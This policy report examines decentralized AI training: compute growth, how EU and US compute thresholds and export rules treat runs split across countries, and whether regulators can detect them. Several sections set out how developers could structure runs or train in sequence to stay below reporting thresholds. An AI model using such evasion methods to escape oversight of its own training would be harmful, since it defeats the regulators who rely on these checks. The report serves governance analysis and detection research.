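Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Its miners earn money by running machines that compete to solve a simple, repetitive calculation. Epoch AI took a mining company's figure of $30 million for each exahash per second of capacity (10¹⁸ attempts at the calculation per second) and multiplied it by the network's total of 943 to get about $28 billion. That would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines cannot train models, so the comparison only shows how much investment a network can attract when it pays well. Bitcoin miners also don't need fast connections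 or matching hardware.

From these two cases, Epoch AI inferred that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current computation, and that the fast growth could last 3 to 6 years. The duration does not follow from the size of the increase, because at 20-fold a year, growth by a factor of 50 takes 1.3 years and growth by a factor of 5,000 takes 2.8. After 2.8 years, a frontier growing 5-fold a year would have reached about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and even a network as large as Bitcoin's would reach only about a twentieth of that. Epoch AI's comparisons thus support its pessimism more strongly than its growth rates do.

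A third possible source is chips that already exist. The largest data centers held about 300,000 H100 equivalents in late 2025, less than 2% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute that year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the share was probably still under half even with Google's and Meta's AI laboratories included.

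Other companies run their own services on the rest, so it is not necessarily idle. It may also become harder to get. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When customers will pay for every available hour on a chip, its owner has less reason to lend it to a training network.

### The gap in December 2026

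Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still within the range that Epoch AI gave for 2025. It used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished almost 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 5-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. If decentralized training and the frontier both kept growing at that rate, the gap would never close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of another year of 20-fold growth.

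At least one larger model has followed. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early training run of a 100-billion-parameter model, split into 16 stages that ran on single chips around the world. The run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. A model of this size would have to train on about 800 billion tokens to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B. *Orion-100B* presents the run more as a test of speed than as a finished model.

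BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on Covenant AI's former subnet. Training an ordinary model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. The first large model from the project that replaced Templar had 8.6 billion parameters.

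The frontier side of the comparison changed in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented data on how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

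In a comment on the same post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, were probably exceptions that had used more compute. Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model planned for 2027. The next table compares these figures with Covenant-72B. The last column shows how long catching up would take if the gap closed by a factor of 4 a year.

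| Model taken as the frontier | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 1 | Under 210 | Under 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (guess) | 3 | 630 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 (implied by Epoch AI's gap) | 6 | 1,300 | 5.1 |
| Anthropic's next large model (guess) | 15 | 3,100 | 5.8 |

The gap could therefore be 200-fold or less, or more than 3,000-fold, depending on which model is used for comparison. Anthropic may also be an unusual company to compare against. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

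Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralized runs would reach a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.8 years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, and in 3.3 years if it grew 5-fold a year. This timing matters more than whether they catch up with the frontier if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, because that ability would be no safer once the frontier had moved on.

### Why better algorithms help both sides

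Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress. If a new method makes training twice as efficient and everyone can use it, a decentralized network and a large company both get twice as much from their chips. The ratio between them stays the same, but both need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and less than 5 × 10²³ in 2029. A network that never grew beyond the scale of Covenant-72B could therefore train such a model by 2029 if it had the same algorithms and lost nothing to slow links, but the companies would have moved further ahead by then.

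In practice, companies benefit more than a network open to strangers. They keep many of their methods secret, so the network can use only what is public or what its own researchers find. Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts model is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

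Progress in reinforcement learning, by contrast, could make distant machines more useful, because they can generate answers over slow connections. Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, show how much this phase can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning, although it needed a central cluster and another company's pretrained model.

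### What small sites cost

Someone who can buy all the chips for a frontier run will normally put them in one place. By Epoch AI's rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on eight-chip sites needs about seven times as many chips as a run at a single site, and about seven times the electricity if it takes equally long. The single-site run would use 24,000 chips, which would draw 24 to 48 megawatts at one to two kilowatts per chip. Many existing data centers are larger than that, so no one would need to split a run of this size for lack of power.

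Even projects without much money can find it easier to train on one cluster than on many. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project whose computing power was donated by a single foundation. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token, and training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest completed run by strangers.

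Splitting a training run across sites makes more sense when power is scarce, and Transformer pointed out that five gigawatts is difficult to find in one place even in the United States. So far, companies have kept enlarging their sites, as Epoch AI expected. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If the computation in frontier runs keeps growing 5-fold a year, the largest runs will eventually need longer training times or more than one site.

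Lorica considers replacing a one-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites. If each site trained its own replica, Epoch AI's rule would give a penalty of a factor of about 2, so together the sites would do the useful work of a campus half the size. Dedicated fiber could avoid the penalty, but it would mean paying for forty fast connections.

Spare power isn't always available for small sites, either. Lorica cites a simulation in which two AI sites in San Francisco, totaling 11 megawatts, overloaded a transformer. In another, the grid had enough spare capacity for a 25-megawatt site near Houston at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Regulators may also count small sites as one large site. A new rule in parts of the eastern United States does this for related facilities within a mile of each other if their total demand reaches 50 megawatts.

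Even an inefficient training run can be worthwhile on idle chips, because their owners have already paid for them. A training network only has to offer owners more than the cost of electricity and the trouble of taking part. However, the chips must stay idle long enough, and a sixfold penalty also multiplies the electricity bill by six.

Politics can rule out the cheapest arrangement. Texas's incoming governor has promised to pause approvals of new data centers, Lorica notes, and a company facing such a pause might have to use several smaller sites elsewhere. Governments that share the cost of a model might each insist on keeping their chips at home. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would also pay more, but would still have to obtain the chips. The penalty for splitting training across sites would be far smaller for a few countries with a thousand or more chips per site than for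 21,000 owners of single servers.

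## The EU AI Act and US state laws: how a run in several countries is counted

A company could split a frontier run among a few large sites in different countries without losing much efficiency, but the laws that regulate the largest models would still treat it as one run. These laws set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, and count all the computation behind a model, wherever it took place. They differ in what makes a developer subject to them.

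| Law | Threshold | What brings a developer under the law | Does the place of training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Placing the model on the EU market | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training the model, or starting to | The text does not mention it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training a model that has a link to New York | Yes, training partly in New York is such a link |

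### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, once a provider places them on the EU market. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate models below the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

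Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks. In a DiLoCo run every site holds a full copy of the model, so the provider would presumably have to protect every site.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers must count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including later training and the generation of private training data. They can use the 6 × N × D rule or start from the hardware:

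compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The formula does not include location. If a model is made by averaging or merging weights, the guidelines require the provider to count the computation used to produce all of them. DiLoCo averages its replicas at every outer step, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by calling each replica a separate model.

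The guidelines do not specify whether providers must count the computation behind updates that a decentralized run discards. Providers must count the computation used to generate training examples, including examples they later discard. In Covenant-72B, participants submitted an average of 24.4 updates per round, and the system used 16.9. Counting the discarded updates would raise Covenant-72B's total by about 44%.

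The other question is how much of the computation for reinforcement learning must be counted. In INTELLECT-2, contributors did about 80% of the computation by generating answers. Providers must count this work if the answers are private, but can leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A project that published all its contributors' answers might therefore leave out most of its reinforcement learning. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data can be hard to tell apart from other public data. It may not accept this use of the exception, since a project knows which data it generated itself.

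The Act applies to providers in any country if they place a model on the EU market, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Since developers plan their computation in advance, the two weeks can start before training begins.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

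The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The official text of July 2026 still had the same threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning any person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law counts integer operations as well as FLOP, so a developer could not avoid it by switching to chips that calculate with whole numbers.

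The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning.

The rules are less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. If the original took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuned version seems to be a frontier model too. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The second company may have used very little, so it probably isn't a frontier developer, though the wording is open to dispute.

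All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and publish basic information about a frontier model when they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report to the state, by default every three months, on the risks of using their models internally.

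Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Every participant in the decentralized training runs for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had the full model throughout. This would not have counted as deployment, even if the models had been large enough for the law to apply, because of the exception for development.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York," according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that SB 53 has no such limit and suggests that the limit could help New York defend its law against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause.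 This constitutional doctrine restricts how far a state can regulate business in other states. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, which would matter if one organized a split run.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also has a threshold of 10²⁶. It follows the other two laws in many respects, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

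### A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six countries

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread equally over sites in France, Japan, India, Brazil, Canada and the United States, where the site is in California. Each site has 8,000 chips and runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip achieves 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in Covenant-72B, the computation at one site is

8,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 4.8 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

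The laws apply to the run's total of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't matter legally that each site's share is a third of the American thresholds and more than three times the European one. The run would pass the EU threshold on day 5 and the American ones on day 50.

Splitting the run makes the thresholds easier to reach. By Epoch AI's rule, six replicas need about 1.4 times as much computation as one site to reach the same quality. A model that would take 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one data center would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ across six. Splitting that run would therefore push it over California's threshold.

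Whether the laws apply to the full run depends mostly on who the developer is and what happens to the model afterward.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling in Europe and California | Applies | Applies |
| Company keeping the model for itself abroad | Usually doesn't apply, with exceptions for some internal uses | The definition fits, but its reach abroad is uncertain |
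| Open collective with no legal person in charge | May apply, perhaps to a coordinator | Unclear whether anyone qualifies as the developer |

#### The company that sells in Europe and California

The company is a provider under the AI Act even if its headquarters and all its sites are outside Europe. It has to notify the Commission, and moving the French site to Norway or Kenya would not change this. In California, the company is a frontier developer and must publish its report on the model by the time it releases the model. If its revenue is above $500 million, the further duties also apply.

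#### The company that keeps the model for itself

Suppose a Japanese company trains the same model, with a sixth of the training in France, and uses it only in its own offices in Tokyo. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. The company does not do this, so the training in France would not by itself make it a provider.

The European Commission also treats some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. This covers work that a company must do to serve its customers and decisions that affect people's rights in the Union. The Act would probably apply if a company used its model to screen job applicants in Paris, but probably not if it used the model only for its own research. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if the company designed a drug with the model and sold the drug in Europe years later. The guidelines call for a case-by-case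 assessment, so a company can't easily know in advance whether it needs to notify anyone.

SB 53 covers internal use more directly, because it applies to training and does not require a sale. Under the law's text, the Japanese company is a frontier developer and, if it is large enough, must send California its assessments of the risks from internal use. The text doesn't require any connection to the state. A court might not let California regulate a foreign company with no business there, but the site in California gives the state a better claim. If the company moved that site to Texas, it would still meet the definition, but California's claim would be much weaker. Under the RAISE Act, the site's location would decide whether the law applies, since a single site in New York means that development took place partly in the state.

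#### The open collective

Finally, suppose that strangers train the model together and publish its weights for free. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body" that develops a model, so the group does not need to be a company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a model is developed for a collaboration or consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, but the group itself might be.

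The decentralized runs so far had coordinators that would have been easy to identify, such as Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI for Covenant-72B. The guidelines would be harder to apply to a collective whose members agreed on everything through a voting program.

The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay. Volunteers who train a model as a hobby might not be covered. A network that pays participants in tokens and has investors hoping to profit looks more commercial. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they lose these exemptions if their model has systemic risk.

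Even if a collective counts as a provider, the rules would be hard to enforce against it. A collective without revenue could face a fine of up to €15 million, but the Commission would have to find someone to pay it. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but this would achieve little once people had copied the weights. Uploading a model to a public repository does not make the repository its provider. The Commission would have more influence over companies that built the model into products. If the collective's terms clearly excluded the EU market, a company that sold such a product there would become the model's provider.

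SB 53 does not define "person", so it is unclear whether a loose group can be one. If it cannot, the state would have to look at the group's members. Each of six equal contributors used only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. Someone who organized the run may have "initiated the training", but the definition also requires that this person used, or intended to use, enough computing power. A court could decide that the organizer uses the contributors' machines, since they run the organizer's program, or that the contributors use the machines themselves.

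### Training one after another

Six developers could also avoid slow links by training in turns. Each would train the latest published model with another 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publish the result.

The AI Act treats training by or on behalf of one provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however many stages the training has. A separate developer who modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

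| Developer | Compute before its turn (10²⁵ FLOP) | Its own share, relative to that | Provider by the one-third rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | – | Yes, as the original developer |
| Second | 3.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Third | 6.7 | 50% | Yes |
| Fourth | 10 | 33.3% | No |
| Fifth | 13.3 | 25% | No |
| Sixth | 16.7 | 20% | No |

By this rule, the last three developers could double the computation behind the model without any of them becoming its provider. But the rule is only indicative. A developer becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the European Commission could decide that one of these modifications did. It could also treat six developers as a consortium if they had planned the sequence together.

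Under SB 53, the model would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations during the fourth developer's turn, if earlier developers' computation counts. But no single developer would have used that many operations, so perhaps none would be a frontier developer. The drawback is that training would take 600 days instead of 100, because only 8,000 chips would work on the model at once instead of 48,000, and newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

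### Dean Ball's argument against compute thresholds

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that decentralized training could undermine compute thresholds. Ball starts with two older objections to these thresholds. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. But raising the threshold leaves out capable models, because developers also learn to get more from the same amount of computation. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP supports the second objection, but it does not concern splitting training across sites.

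Ball's new objection is that a developer can hide a run's size by splitting it among several data centers. The main example is "know your customer" rules, which require data centers to check the identity of customers who might be training large models. To spare ordinary customers, these rules apply only above a threshold of computation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Ball points out that a developer could stay below the threshold at each facility by splitting the run into as few as three or four parts.

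For example, if every data center had to check customers who used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, none would have to check the customer behind the six-country run, because each would supply only a third of that amount.

Ball was cautious about how likely this was, because the leading companies had little reason to hide and nobody knew whether a run could span data centers with different owners or different chips. Later experiments showed that both were possible for smaller models. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers from many contributors, and Google combined two generations of its chips in one run. Ball thought training on millions of personal devices was unlikely, and it still is.

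The argument is strong against limits on what a customer does at one facility, but weaker against the AI Act and SB 53, which count the total operations in a run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this count does not depend on particular infrastructure, and that developers cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. Splitting a run to avoid the threshold does not reduce the number of operations, and usually increases it.

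The same article concedes that a threshold is useless if regulators cannot find out whether a developer has crossed it. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and a regulator could use those records to calculate how much computation a customer used. But a customer of six companies in six countries gets six bills, and no regulator is entitled to see them all. The article mentions proposals to monitor usage below the threshold for signs of "structuring", a banking term for dividing a large transaction into parts too small to report. It also warns that data centers could move to countries with weaker rules.

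A regulator can also estimate the size of a run from a model's published weights, which reveal the number of parameters. A model with 1.3 trillion parameters, trained at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The developer could claim to have used less text, but unusually good test results would make that hard to believe. An open collective would therefore struggle to hide the size of its run after publishing the model. A company that kept the weights secret could hide it much more easily, and regulators would depend largely on what the company and its employees told them.

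### Is sending an update an export?

A run in six countries also sends the model across borders, thousands of times if it uses DiLoCo. Export controls could therefore apply long before anyone sells the model.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover models with published weights, and it made broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the framework and would withdraw it.

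If the rule had stayed in force, the six-country run would have reached the rule's threshold halfway through. From day 50, sending the full weights from California to India could have required a license. It is harder to say whether the rule would have covered the replicas' updates. An update is a list of changes to the model, so it is of little use to someone without the model, but a site that already has the model needs only the update to reconstruct the new version. An export rule that covered complete weights but not updates would let a developer legally send an early version abroad and then bring it up to date.

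With pipeline parallelism, a developer might not need to send weights across borders at all. If all copies of a given stage were in one country, each layer would stay where it was trained, and only activations and their gradients would cross the border. A control on weights would not block these transfers, even though the countries would together have built a model that none of them could have exported whole.

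An export rule could also cover AI technology in general, not only weights. In 2020, China added some AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. A country could restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but exempt technology that was already public.

If a company from that country used DiLoCo to train a restricted model partly in Brazil, it would place a full copy of the model there, which could count as deploying it abroad even if nobody in Brazil used it. An open collective with members in that country could argue that its work was public, but its latest update would be public only if outsiders could download it during training. The argument would have been stronger for Covenant-72B, which anyone with enough chips could join, than for INTELLECT-1, whose organizers chose the participants.

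## Oversight when no country hosts the whole run

A threshold for total compute applies whether a training run takes place in one country or six, but a regulator can't enforce it without knowing that the run exists. If the whole run is on one campus, the host government can start by looking there, but if it is split equally among sites in six countries, each government can see at most a sixth of the run and may not know that the other sites exist.

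### What makes a frontier run recognizable

A host country can recognize a frontier run if its authorities can learn that someone is using a very large number of AI chips on its territory and that these chips are training one of the largest models of the time. The number of chips is hard to conceal at a single large site, but even there their purpose is less obvious. Photographs and electricity bills don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. To find out, a government needs records, an inspection or information from someone who works there.

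Splitting a run weakens some signs of it and leaves others as strong as before.

| Sign | Effect of splitting the run | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Lower at each site, at least as high in total | Grid operators, each for its own part |
| Buildings | Smaller and farther apart | Planning authorities, satellite operators |
| Network links | Dedicated fiber for lockstep training, ordinary connections for DiLoCo | Network operators |
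| Chip purchases | At least as many chips in total | Chip makers, sellers and their governments |
| Spending | At least as high in total | Banks, investors, auditors |
| Staff | At least as many people | Employees and former employees |

The totals do not fall because a split run needs at least as much computation as a run at one site, and usually more.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for regulating AI through computing power on four properties. Governments can detect computing power, deny people access to it, and measure it, and its supply chain is concentrated. Splitting a run mainly affects detection. It also complicates measurement, because someone has to add up the parts. The supply chain stays the same, since small data centers use chips from the same factories as large ones.

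The supply chain for AI chips depends on very few companies, as described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China's emerging chip industry is the main exception.

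Money and staff are also hard to hide. By the proposal's figures, an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 50,000 would have cost around $1.6 billion. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Any of them could report a secret project, and spreading it over more sites usually means more people know something about it.

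Smaller sites are harder to detect from their buildings and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think data centers with the capacity of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with the capacity of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. In the earlier example of a run in six countries, each site had 8,000 chips that were more than twice as fast as the H100, giving it the capacity of more than 16,000 H100s. Foreign intelligence services could therefore probably find every site, though they might not discover that the six were training one model.

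### The 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave a definition of such a cluster for use until the Commerce Department set its own:

- The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
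- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects them, directly or through other machines.
- Together they could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

A cluster of about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed.

Because of the order's wording on co-location, the duty to report clusters applied to each data center separately, whatever model its chips were training. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This requirement did not depend on location, so splitting a run across sites would not have exempted the developer.

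The order also planned for American cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. For these reports, the temporary definition covered a model only if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a co-located cluster of the size described above. A foreign customer's run across several data centers might therefore have fallen outside the definition, however many operations it took.

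The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers in January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. According to the Federal Register (2024), the rules would have required companies to report every quarter on their recent activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions for reporting would have had to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

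Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* quotes a proposed definition of a cluster that no longer mentions co-location but raises the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Separate buildings with a very fast link could arguably have counted as one cluster under this definition. The links between the four regions in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so those sites could not have counted as one cluster under a definition that assumes joint training needs fast links.

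President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. This left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out.

### MIRI's proposal to register small clusters

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development well before it reaches superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would both have needed approval.

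Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present at the training facility and approve the run in writing. An open run with anonymous participants has no such facility, so it could hardly meet this condition.

The treaty would also cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s if at least one of the following applies:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
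- The chips "are networked to perform workloads together".

The last condition covers distributed training even over slow links. INTELLECT-1's servers on three continents would have counted as one cluster because they trained one model together.

| Rule | Minimum capacity | When chips at different sites count together |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | About 100,000 H100s | Never |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | If data center networking above 300 gigabits per second connects them |
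| MIRI proposal, 2025 | More than 16 H100s | If their links exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together |

Within 120 days, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register the type, number, location and connections of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declaration.

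The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also want to spare hobbyists, few of whom own that much hardware.

The condition on joint work closes a gap in the earlier US definitions, but authorities can apply it only if they know the chips are working together. Because a register lists only the clusters that are declared, the proposal also relies on sales records, interviews with data center technicians, intelligence agencies, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which a country can request at a site it suspects. It would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility.

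Better algorithms would gradually undermine any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same hold on dangerous abilities, the limit would have to fall just as fast, and after three years it would be

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 H100s

Governments would then have to monitor individual chips. This is one reason the proposal also bans research that makes frontier training more efficient. That ban may be even harder to enforce than a ban on large runs.

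Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. The technical prospects look better, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would require special verification hardware in data centers, plus a jointly checked data center for examining confidential information without revealing it. Some other AI-related activities would probably be harder to verify, according to the report.

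### How worried should governments be?

Kryś and colleagues see several ways split training could weaken oversight. A developer could use compute structuring to hide a run's size from cloud companies. Advanced models could spread to more people, since groups without a large data center could train them together. Governments could also find that shutting down a few sites no longer stops a dangerous system.

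Cloud companies might detect a divided run from how much data their customers exchange and with which addresses, but they would have to share this information with each other. Kryś and colleagues note that replicas in INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and they think developers could probably disguise such traffic. They also warn that checks on cloud customers are not developing fast enough.

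Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is likely feasible*. They derive a detection method from what cloud companies can realistically observe, and they report that it efficiently detects the evasion scenarios they analyzed. The method is most useful when developers rent their chips, and less useful when a company owns its data centers or when cloud companies are in countries that refuse to cooperate.

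Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies owned enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all of a company's sites together. A government could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already knew who rented large amounts of computing power. Heim and Pilz also expected that linking distant sites would require so much new fiber that the construction would be easy to notice.

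Google's 2026 test weakened the argument about fiber because it used connections that data centers commonly have already, though the model had only 12 billion parameters. The argument about ownership is stronger, because DiLoCo reduces the data that sites exchange but not the number of chips they need. Transformer itself warned that a shift to reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

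Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to remain effective. The largest companies can adopt any improvement in low-communication training themselves, and they will still have more chips than anyone else. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which makes them too expensive for most people. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should also consider memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. Controls on the links between distant sites would be less effective, because those links no longer need to be fast.

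Mueller, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is more skeptical, calling AI compute "just distributed computing" and arguing that governing it would require total control over the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic. This seems too pessimistic for frontier training, which still depends on specialized chips from a few suppliers. Mueller's argument would become more convincing if ordinary computers could train dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* itself warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

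Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, but points out that they limit what governments can achieve by regulating large data centers. If strangers can train a model of a certain size on scattered machines, rules for large sites cannot reliably prevent the training of models that size. The largest completed run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rules for large sites can therefore still cover the models that current laws treat as most dangerous, but governments probably could not enforce MIRI's much lower limit of 10²² FLOP without also tracking small clusters.

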